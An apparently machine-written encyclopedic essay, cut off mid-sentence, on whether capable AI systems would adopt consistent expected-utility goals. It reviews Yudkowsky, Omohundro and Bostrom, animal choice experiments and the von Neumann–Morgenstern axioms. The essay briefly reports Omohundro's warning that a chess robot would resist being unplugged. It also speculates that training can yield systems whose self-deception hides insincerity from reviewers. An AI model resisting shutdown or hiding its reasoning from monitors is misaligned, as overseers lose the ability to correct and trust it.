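# Whether optimising machines could escape the messy motives of evolved minds and pursue logically consistent goals

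## The question and the argument

People and other animals act on many motives at once, and these do not add up to one purpose. Someone with a free evening may want to finish some work, eat, sleep and ring a friend, and their choice depends on the hour, the company and how tired they are. The next evening, with the same options, they may do the opposite, and they may regret it both times. By contrast, the designers of a textbook chess program give it one measure, such as the number of games it wins, and it ranks every outcome it can predict by that measure alone.

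Since 2001, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that very capable machines could keep this single-mindedness. Some argue that even a machine that started with muddled motives would come to pursue consistent goals, because inconsistency would stop it from achieving some of its goals. If they are right, people can predict a good deal about advanced AI without knowing how it will be built.

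### Terms

A *drive* is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something, and it may not fit with the agent's other tendencies. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is a means to something else. If someone wants to see the sea, buying a train ticket is an instrumental goal, and they should stop wanting the ticket if a friend offers them a lift. Drives are more persistent, so someone with a sweet tooth still craves sweet food after learning that the sweetener in it has no calories.

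A *preference* is a disposition to rank one outcome at least as high as another. If an agent's preferences fit together well enough, an observer can represent them by giving each outcome a number, and that assignment of numbers is the agent's *utility function*. When the agent does not know what its actions will lead to, the number attached to each possible outcome *w* counts in proportion to its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

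EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. Take a program whose utility is simply games won. A 60 per cent chance of winning ten games, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 6, so the program prefers it to five certain wins. An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent whose choices an observer can represent as picking the option with the highest such total. The definition does not require the agent to do the sum, or to have a utility function written down anywhere inside it. *Consistent* preferences (many sources say "coherent") are those that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which forbid, among other things, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

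*Optimisation* is any process that searches among options for one that scores high on some measure. Natural selection and the training of an AI system both do this. What the process produces need not have that measure as its goal. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, for example, but people mostly want food, comfort and company.

Most of the evidence about present-day machines comes from large language models, which developers make in two stages, neither of which involves writing a utility function into the network. In pretraining, they adjust a network until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of mostly human text. Abilities such as translation and summarising emerge from this stage without being part of the objective, as an explainer from the University of New Mexico points out. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples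 of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score, which often reflects the judgement of human raters. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written "constitution".

### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky (2001) discussed the contrast between evolved and designed motives early and at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wanted to describe an AI that would benefit people and go on doing so as it rewrote itself.

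Yudkowsky called the human goal system a "godawful mess". He could find no single level at which a person's final goals sit. Depending on how one looks, they might be the philosophy the person professes, the emotions, or pain and pleasure. He blamed the way evolution accumulates parts. General reasoning evolved late, so simple behaviours already had their own machinery, even where reasoning could have produced them as special cases. He also held that evolved motives centre on their owner because selection worked mainly on individuals. On this view, selection added selfishness to minds, and a designer who leaves it out has nothing to suppress. If someone punched a young AI, it would feel no urge to hit back and would retaliate only if doing so served its other goals.

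Yudkowsky proposed replacing this mess with a "cleanly causal" goal system that contains only decisions, beliefs and final goals (which he calls "supergoals"). An instrumental goal is just a belief that one event leads to another, and its desirability comes entirely from what it is likely to bring about. In his numerical example, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If A's consequences turn out to be less valuable, so that A is worth only 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and E's value falls to 8.35, because E has no value of its own.

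Formally, the desirability of an outcome is the sum, over all final goals, of the degree to which it fulfils each goal multiplied by that goal's weight. The desirability of an action is the probability-weighted average of the desirability of its possible outcomes. This is the expected utility formula again, with the weighted sum in place of U. The formula allows many final goals, but Yudkowsky wanted a benevolent AI to have only one, which he called Friendliness. Self-improvement would matter to such a machine only because a better machine could do more good.

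He contrasted this with a system in which desirability spreads by association. Suppose such a machine wants loud noises and notices that lightning comes with thunder. It comes to want bright flashes too, and starts blinking its monitor on and off, though this makes no noise.

An instrumental goal can be about as persistent as a drive and still give way to evidence in the end. One might doubt this, because curiosity usually leads nowhere and a machine that was curious only as a means to an end might soon give it up. Yudkowsky answered this objection with a calculation. Suppose the programmers tell the machine that curiosity succeeds only about once in a thousand tries but then brings a large benefit, and the machine believes this with 98 per cent confidence. After 1,694 failures in a row its confidence is still 90 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent only after 6,086.

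Yudkowsky did not expect a real machine to be this tidy. Limited computing power would force it to use rules of thumb and plan piecemeal, and the clean formula would be the standard that its workings approximated. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updates his account of what the top goal should be, but the structure matters more here, and he offered it mainly as a recommendation to designers. He thought that a mature self-modifying AI would correct disharmonies its programmers had left in it, but he did not rest his case on machines of every origin ending up alike.

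The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made that broader claim in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), arguing that self-improvement leads systems to converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's economic theory. In a talk that September, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he said that any starting point, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers, would lead to the same small class of systems. These systems keep a utility function, which encodes their preferences, separate from a probability distribution, which encodes their beliefs. Economists had devised this model for human beings, whom it describes rather badly, and Omohundro expected it to describe AIs much better. He reasoned that a system able to inspect and alter itself has an incentive to remove whatever wastes its resources.

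A machine can converge in this way and still have several interests. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk from the year before, imagines a chess-playing machine whose makers also want it to play checkers. It has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other, and a utility function fixes that weighting. A person choosing between two games may have no fixed weighting, or one that changes from day to day.

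Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, then asked what such systems would have in common. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In the terms set out above, these are instrumental goals, since a chess machine would protect itself only in order to win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" on similar grounds. He remarked that it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist, whereas nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, even though filing one may serve many purposes.

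The same paper contains the best-known statement of how far a machine's motives could lie from ours. Bostrom began with an alien. Since it evolved, it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and its offspring, and if its species were social, it might also resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its one fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, and he thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He generalised the point as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He avoided "rationality" because some philosophers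 regard certain basic preferences as irrational in themselves.

The thesis is only about which goals a mind could possibly have, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice. He also allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might be an exception and inherit that brain's evolved motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but developers train them on human writing, so the exception is relevant to them in a way that was easy to overlook in 2012. The thesis also leaves open whether a mind's goals are consistent with one another, so a machine could have thoroughly alien motives that are as muddled as a human's.

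Some writers who accept the break with evolution don't expect machines to have tidy goals. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, traces our intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example of it had evolved. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" covers two separate things. He describes evolved creatures as having bundles of drives that hold across contexts and belong to a coherent self, and digital systems as having narrow targets that depend on the context. This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's view, in which human motives are the scattered ones.

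### The argument in five steps

The case for consistent machines draws on all three of the earlier writers. Laid out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Evolved motives are inconsistent because of how natural selection built them.
2. Machines need not share the causes that made evolved motives inconsistent.
3. Consistency is a definite standard, and it restricts how an agent can behave.
4. Inconsistent agents lose by their own lights, so capable agents have both a reason and the means to become consistent.
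5. Capable machines will therefore pursue consistent goals.

Steps 1 and 2 concern origins, and could at most establish that a machine *might* be free of humans' muddled motives. The claim that it *will* be depends on step 4. If inconsistency did agents little harm, or if they had no good way to repair it, machines could stay as muddled as their training left them. Step 3 matters because, if an observer could describe any behaviour as consistent, step 5 would be true of every machine and useless for prediction.

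The conclusion can survive without step 2 if step 4 is true. Even if language models pick up conflicting motives from human text, someone who accepts step 4 can reply that a capable enough model would later rid itself of the conflicts. Without step 4, the argument depends on what training puts into machines.

Step 5 is also only about consistent preferences. An agent with consistent preferences can care about many things, provided it has settled how they trade off. An argument for consistency therefore does not by itself show that a machine would be a *fixed-goal agent*, a much more specific kind of agent whose reasoning and learning all serve one unchanging final goal.

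Whether consistent goals in machines would be good for people is a separate question, and the early writers stressed different sides of it. Yudkowsky wanted designers to be strongly prejudiced in favour of clean goal systems. He thought that an AI which took benevolence as its standard would treat its own lapses as errors and correct them, whereas a patchwork of rules imposed from outside would fail as the AI grew more intelligent. Omohundro thought consistent goals called for caution, because an agent that ranks all outcomes by one function has reason to protect that function, and itself, from interference. He warned that even his chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it unless it was designed very carefully, because it could not win games while switched off.

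## Why evolved minds have many conflicting drives

Step 1 of the argument holds that natural selection left people and animals with conflicting motives. This requires that selection produce creatures that pursue things other than reproductive success, and that those things conflict. Selection almost certainly does produce such creatures. It is harder to tell whether their motives conflict, because some animals choose very consistently and some choices that seem muddled turn out to be good ones.

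### Adaptations and fitness

Biologists use *fitness* to mean, roughly, an organism's expected contribution to later generations. Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, but organisms do not necessarily try to maximise it. A finch cannot perceive how many grandchildren a seed will bring, and the outcome comes far too late to guide its next meal. Selection could only equip finches to respond to detectable cues that were linked to reproductive success in their ancestors' surroundings, such as the taste of a seed or the shadow of a hawk. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point in the early 1990s by describing organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and it keeps operating whether or not it still helps.

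Appetite for sugar is the standard example. For most of human history, the sweetest foods people could find were ripe fruit and honey. Both were rich in energy, but fruit was seasonal and honey was hard to get. People who enjoyed sweetness and ate plenty of it when they could were better nourished in lean months and probably left more children on average. They did not need to know anything about energy. The appetite also did not need an upper limit suited to permanent plenty, which never occurred. Factories now produce sweet food cheaply all year, and the same appetite leads people to eat more than is good for their teeth or hearts.

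Many of the same people also want to be healthy and attractive, and those wishes have their own evolutionary histories. Each could work well enough in the conditions that shaped it, even if people have no fixed rate for trading one against another in a supermarket.

When two rules of behaviour work equally well in the environment where they evolve, selection also does not favour one over the other. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that such rules may perform very differently in a new environment, including a laboratory, and some may do very badly. Bad decisions in new surroundings can therefore occur even if selection worked well in the old ones.

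### Where the conflicts come from

Evolved drives conflict partly because of how natural selection works. Yudkowsky describes it as trial-and-error design without intelligence or foresight, in which mutations come one at a time. His example is pain, which discourages whatever led to it, signals damage and takes over the sufferer's attention. For an animal that cannot reason, this is much better than no feedback. A reasoning creature could manage without pain, by working out that putting more weight on a broken toe would make it harder to cross rooms in future. But reasoning evolved late, when replacing the automatic system would have taken many simultaneous mutations. People therefore have both pain and reasoning, and pain can go on tormenting them when they can do nothing about its cause.

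Evolved minds also have limited capacity for computation. Glimcher (2022) argues that human choice is "efficiently irrational". Making a choice mechanism more precise takes resources, and each further gain in precision brings less benefit, so beyond some point it is better to tolerate mistakes. An animal comparing two nearly identical berries loses little by picking the worse one, but its choices will look inconsistent if it faces the same pair often enough.

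Needs also change with the state of the body. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but they aren't irrational, because the diner's state differs each time. An animal that switches between several drives may likewise be acting just as a consistent agent would in the same body.

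Social life can cause the motives people profess to differ from those their behaviour serves. Yudkowsky imagines four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe, twenty thousand years ago. One admits to wanting the perks and wins no support. Another wants to serve the tribe but accurately expects to do as well as anybody else, and so has nothing special to promise. A third wants the perks and lies about it, but the tribe is good at detecting lies. The last wants to serve the tribe and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others, so he can make grand promises with a clear conscience. Yudkowsky argues that, over many generations, this favours people who seek status while honestly believing they seek it for others' sake.

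The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue that such explanations are incomplete. They distinguish a bias in what someone believes from a bias in how well their decisions turn out, and hold that only the latter has to be suboptimal. A walker who overestimates the chance that a rustle is a snake may still act for the best, because a needless detour does much less harm than a bite. So an explanation of self-deception has to show why selection distorted people's beliefs instead of leaving them accurate and changing how people act on them. In the story of the four chiefs, the reason is that other members of the tribe can partly read a candidate's beliefs, but the story is a thought experiment, not evidence that this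 happened.

### What animals choose

If drives conflict, animals should sometimes choose in cycles, preferring one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A field experiment in Algonquin Provincial Park, Ontario, in the autumn of 1997 tested this on twelve wild gray jays that were storing raisins for the winter. Each bird could hop into either of two wire-mesh tubes. Option *a* was one raisin 28 cm inside, *b* was two raisins at 42 cm, and *c* was three raisins at 56 cm. Going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. Every bird made 50 choices between each pair of options, and the order of the pairs varied between birds.

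All twelve jays took *a* more often than *b* (71 per cent of the time on average) and *b* more often than *c* (82 per cent). A bird with a fixed ranking should then have taken *a* over *c* most of the time, but on average the jays did so on only 48 per cent of visits, and no bird showed a statistically significant preference for *a*. A simple rule of taking the safer option unless the other holds much more food would explain this, because one extra raisin would not tempt a jay deeper but two might.

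The result falls short of a complete cycle. Three birds chose *c* over *a* often enough to look significant when taken singly, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. Another possibility is that each jay wavered between several rankings, all of them consistent. This can be checked, because whenever a bird's current ranking puts *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, it must also put *a* above *c*. It follows that

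P(*a* over *c*) ≥ P(*a* over *b*) + P(*b* over *c*) − 1.

With the jays' averages, the right-hand side is 53 per cent, only slightly above the 48 per cent observed. But one bird took *b* over *c* on all 50 visits and *a* over *b* on 78 per cent of them. If it had been switching between consistent rankings, it should have taken *a* over *c* at least 78 per cent of the time, but it did so only 48 per cent of the time. For that bird, at least, the value of a raisin in a tube seems to have depended on what was in the other tube.

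Shafir, Waite and Smith, in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a third option changed both species' relative preference between the original two. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, shows a clearer cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a cycle even when each member is consistent, as can happen in majority voting, but the researchers ruled this out. They had to search for doses that produced the effect reliably, so it may not be typical of how worms choose.

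Many animals pass tests of this kind. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked genetically distinct lines of females in a single consistent order, and that their choices raised the number of offspring they had. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* gives the number of lines as ten, and also lists consistent pairwise choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that 36 of 40 female fish chose among three males without a cycle. This is somewhat more than the 30 expected by chance, since a fish choosing at random would avoid a cycle three times in four.

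Bodily state explains at least some of the failures. Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave starlings a choice between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one, with the same ratio of food to waiting time. They also trained the birds with a worse third option, or *decoy*, which came in two versions. Researchers had previously considered it irrational for a decoy to change the preference between the other two options. But animals have to learn about a decoy by eating from it, and one version left the starlings better fed than the other.

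Schuck-Paim and colleagues separated the effects of hunger from those of comparison. Without a decoy, feeding the birds less strengthened their preference for the larger reward. When the experimenters added decoys and let the birds' total food intake differ, preferences shifted in the same direction, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). When they evened out total intake with extra food, they could no longer detect a difference (*p* = 0.68). With only six birds in each group, they could have missed a small effect of comparison. Still, the result shows how researchers can mistake the effects of hunger for inconsistent preferences. It is less clear that hunger explains the jays' choices, since the jays were carrying their raisins away to store and met the pairs in varying orders.

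Hunger can also make choices more consistent. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, whose choices between foods contained several cycles when she was full. Glimcher's account would predict this, since a full monkey loses little by choosing badly. Together, the experiments support a weaker version of step 1 than Yudkowsky's "godawful mess". Evolved creatures can choose in cycles, but many do not in simple tests with food or mates.

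### When an apparently irrational choice is the best one

Even a real cycle of preferences need not be a mistake. In 2014 John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published a model in which an animal that maximises its long-run rate of energy gain will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result depends on two assumptions, that the options available now indicate which will be available soon and that at least one option takes a different length of time to deal with. Unlike the explanation from hunger, the model does not require the animal's state to change.

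A simplified case with fixed times shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal finds two of the three foods below and will find nothing else that day, so only the total energy matters. Any food it leaves alone disappears after a while.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Faced with A and B, the animal should start with A. It finishes after four minutes, while B is still there, and gets 5 + 4 = 9 units. If it started with B, it would lose A and get only 4. Faced with B and C, it should start with B, which takes two minutes and leaves time to begin C, for a total of 10. If it started with C, it would get only 6. Faced with A and C, it can eat only one, because each disappears while it is eating the other, so it should take C for 6 units instead of A for 5. The best choices therefore form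 a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal that followed a fixed ranking of the three foods would get less food than one that chose this way.

The economist Herbert Gintis did not find results like this surprising. He told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the choices only appear to break the rules because there are really more than three options. The example supports this. The animal is choosing between plans, which it ranks consistently: B then C (10), A then B (9), C alone (6), A alone (5) and B alone (4). The cycle appears only if an observer records the first food and ignores what follows. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, said in the same article that foraging animals rarely meet all their options at once. They therefore often evolved to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, which is a different decision from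 choosing between two dishes that an experimenter has put side by side.

Selection can also favour varied choices, even when one choice yields more offspring on average. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* models a population in which each individual makes one decision, and its number of offspring depends on that decision and on chance. If, for example, the decision is whether to nest in a valley or on a hill, each valley nest might produce three offspring in a dry year and each hill nest none, with the numbers reversed in a wet year. If three years in four are dry, a valley nest yields 2.25 offspring on average and a hill nest 0.75, so an individual that wanted as many offspring as possible would always pick the valley. But a lineage that always does so dies out in the first wet year. A lineage whose members pick the valley with a probability of three quarters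 grows 2.25-fold in a dry year and shrinks by a quarter in a wet one, so over three dry years and one wet year it grows about eight and a half times.

In that case the individual really is inconsistent, because it has no stable preference between valley and hill, yet selection still favours the inconsistency. Rivalry can have a similar effect. According to *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, attitudes to risk that look suboptimal for an agent on its own may become competitive as selection pressure increases. Such departures from risk neutrality need not make preferences inconsistent, though, because an agent can dislike risk and still have a utility function.

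### Why people may be less consistent than simpler animals

People break the axioms in well-documented ways. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *Why humans are (sometimes) less rational than other animals* (2013) that the axioms are easier to follow for a creature with a simpler mind, because it notices less about its situation and has fewer kinds of preference to reconcile.

Preferences can depend on context. A polite guest may take a mango from a basket containing many mangoes and a single apple, but an apple when there are plenty of both. This looks like a reversal if we record only which fruit was chosen, but the guest is avoiding taking the last apple. An animal that cares only about taste would choose the same fruit both times. People also value actions for what they express. They may vote in an election they know they cannot swing, or pay more to avoid buying from a company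 they disapprove of. Whether such concerns arise depends on how the choice is presented.

Stanovich also pointed to preferences about preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to want it. If the smoker acts on the craving on some days and resists it on others, their choices will be unstable. A creature that cannot represent its own preferences will never have this conflict. Stanovich thought people come to criticise and change what they want through this conflict, so he did not regard it as a defect to remove.

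The animal evidence only partly supports Stanovich. The worm's cycle shows that a tiny nervous system does not guarantee consistency, and it arose from how single sensory neurons respond to combinations of odours, not from a rich view of the situation. The comparison between species is also uneven. Experimenters mostly test animals on food or mates, with few options that differ in few ways, whereas they often test people on gambles and vary the wording. People might look much more consistent if they were only asked to choose between amounts of food. Even so, Stanovich identified a way greater intelligence could make consistency harder, and it does not depend on evolution having done a poor job.

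### Which causes a machine would share

Step 2 of the argument, that machines need not share the causes of inconsistency in evolved minds, holds for some causes but not others. A designer who starts afresh can leave out appetites that suited environments that no longer exist, and can use reasoning to do what pain does in animals. Training by trial and error resembles natural selection more than this sort of design does, so the strength of this point depends on how developers make the machine. A program also has no hunger. A robot with a battery has something like it, but recharging when the battery runs low is consistent behaviour.

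Limits on computation apply to any physical machine. Developers can give a machine more computing power than evolution could give a brain, which should make errors rarer, but Glimcher's trade-off remains as long as precision requires extra resources. A capable machine would also notice context at least as well as people do. If it valued actions for what they express, or had preferences about its own preferences, it would face the difficulties that Stanovich described. But a machine whose designers gave it a single simple measure of success could register every detail of a situation and value those details only as means to that success.

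Results like McNamara's apply to any agent whose options come and go and take different lengths of time, so a machine that planned well would sometimes appear to choose in cycles too. The machine could still have consistent goals, because its ranking of whole plans could be as orderly as the foraging animal's.

Self-deception depends more on circumstances. Yudkowsky thought a machine would evolve self-serving beliefs only if it had social situations in which it could compete or cooperate, political ones in which it could lie or tell the truth, and something like a human face, which partly reveals what its owner believes and is hard to fake. He held that these conditions could not arise together by accident and that creating them on purpose would be extremely reckless. Developers could still create similar conditions unintentionally if they rewarded a system for persuading people and penalised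 it whenever its reasoning showed signs of insincerity. A system that sincerely overrated its own answers would then have the same advantage as the third candidate for chief.

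## What consistent preferences require

Whether a machine could have consistent goals depends partly on what makes goals inconsistent, and people mean at least three different things by that.

### Three kinds of conflict

Two goals logically contradict each other only when no possible world could satisfy both. For example, if someone wants a lamp to be on at midnight and also wants it to be off at midnight, no amount of money or cleverness could satisfy both wishes.

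More often, goals are compatible in themselves but circumstances rule out achieving both. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who felt obliged to stay with his mother and also to join the Free French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* traces his conflict to more than one moral precept applying to his situation. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if people could always obey all of them in some possible world. By that test the student's principles are consistent, since he could have followed both if the Free French had been fighting near his mother's home.

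Goals can also compete for the same resources without excluding each other. A freelance translator who wants both income and free time can have some of each, but has to decide how much income an hour off is worth. Omohundro's machine had to make the same kind of trade-off between chess and checkers. Decision theory provides a way to check whether the rate at which an agent trades one thing for another in one choice fits the rates implied by its other choices. The theory also applies to Sartre's student, because he can still rank the two lives open to him. A machine may therefore have consistent preferences even if its goals cannot all be achieved together.

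"Logically consistent goals" is a slightly misleading name for what most writers on AI have in mind. Logic allows cycles of preference like the nematodes', but such cycles break a rule that many decision theorists regard as a condition of rationality. That rule needs its own defence, and the usual one is that anyone who breaks it could be exploited through a money pump.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the best-known version of the standard for consistent preferences in the 1940s. They considered preferences over *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

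Write A ≽ B if the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for the lottery that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise C. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the axioms are roughly these:

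- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence.* For any C, and any *p* above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C. Mixing the same thing into both options, with the same probability, leaves their ranking alone.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability *p* for which B ~ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

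Independence is often easy to accept. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. If the toss gives them water, they get the same drink either way, so only the other outcome should affect their choice.

Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that included it. Many people who feel that no chance of death is worth $10 would probably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

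Some philosophers also question transitivity. Suppose a buyer compares the first of three cars with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the third with the first by beauty, because those differences stand out in each pair. The buyer could easily end up with a cycle of preferences, and these philosophers see no reason why that must be a mistake. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

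Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving a number to each outcome, such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The result assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery on a finite set of outcomes. It also assumes that the agent values a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries the same as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

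### Where the numbers come from

To illustrate the theorem, suppose someone choosing how to spend an evening prefers a concert (A) to the cinema (B), and the cinema to staying at home (C). This ranking alone gives little information about how strongly they prefer one option to another, so the numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent it as well as 3, 2 and 1.

To find out more, offer a choice between the cinema for certain and a gamble between the concert and home, and vary the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of the concert, set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. Then

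*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can do the same for a meal out (D). If it is as good as a 40 per cent chance of the concert, then *u*(D) = 0.4.

These numbers predict choices that the person has not been asked to make. For example, a coin toss between the cinema and home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the person should prefer the meal, which has a utility of 0.4. The reason is independence: the cinema is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the concert, so replacing it with that gamble should make no difference, and the coin toss becomes a 35 per cent chance of the concert. The meal is as good as a 40 per cent chance. Both options are now gambles between the same best and worst outcomes, so the better option is the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

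The proof works in much the same way. Continuity gives every outcome a number, independence allows the substitutions, and completeness and transitivity ensure that the resulting comparisons form a single ranking.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 20 gives 30 for the concert, 27 for the cinema, 24 for the meal and 20 for home, and these numbers represent the same preferences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works the same way, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Comparing the gaps between utilities is therefore meaningful, but calling one outcome twice as good as another because its utility is twice as large is not. Utilities also don't measure how much one agent cares compared with another. The same numbers could describe someone desperate to hear the concert and someone mildly bored by all four options.

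### Allais's lotteries

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people make without seeming irrational, but that no utility function fits. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
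| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In the first choice, most people take the safe option, which guarantees a million dollars. In the second, most take the risky option, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10 per cent chance of five million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of one million.

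Let *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of winning nothing, one million and five million. Preferring the safe option in the first choice means that

*u*₁ > 0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₁,

and taking 0.89*u*₁ from both sides leaves

0.11*u*₁ > 0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅.

Preferring the risky option in the second choice means that

0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀,

and taking 0.89*u*₀ from both sides leaves

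0.01*u*₀ + 0.10*u*₅ > 0.11*u*₁.

This is the opposite of the previous result, so no values of *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ satisfy both. The preferences violate the independence axiom because, in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under both options, and without those tickets the two choices are identical.

One reply is that the table leaves something out. Someone who turns down a certain million and then wins nothing may regret it bitterly. In the second choice there is less to regret, because the safe option would probably have paid nothing as well. If so, the $0 in the first choice is really "$0 and regret", with a utility *u*ᵣ of its own, and the first condition becomes

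0.11*u*₁ > 0.01*u*ᵣ + 0.10*u*₅.

Both conditions can now hold, for example when *u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1, *u*₅ = 1.2 and *u*ᵣ is below −1. That is a lot of regret, since it must lower utility by more than winning a million would raise it. But if the extra four million matters less, so that *u*₅ is only 1.11, *u*ᵣ need only be below −0.1. A chooser who minds regret may therefore be consistent. This reply needs a limit, though, because if any feature of a situation could count as part of the outcome, every choice would fit some utility function.

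It also doesn't apply to people who make both choices but would feel no special regret. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks they can still be rational, because they may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst prize plus each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility is the case in which *r*(*p*) = *p*.

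Suppose instead that *r*(*p*) = *p*², and that *u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₅ = 2. In the first choice the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice the safe option is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the risky one 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This person makes both of the usual choices, with fixed utilities and no regret. They are inconsistent by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, so anyone who agrees with Buchak has to deny that rationality requires independence.

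### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires that an agent offered two things either prefer one or be indifferent between them. But an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option would make it prefer that option, but an agent that merely lacks a preference may still lack one after the improvement.

Imagine two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills. A person who wants money has no preference between them, and an extra dollar in either pot would settle the matter at once. This is indifference. Now imagine a choice between a Fabergé egg and the person's own wedding album, which they lost years ago. They may again have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably would not settle anything. If they had been indifferent, it should have done, because

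egg + $1 ≻ egg ~ album

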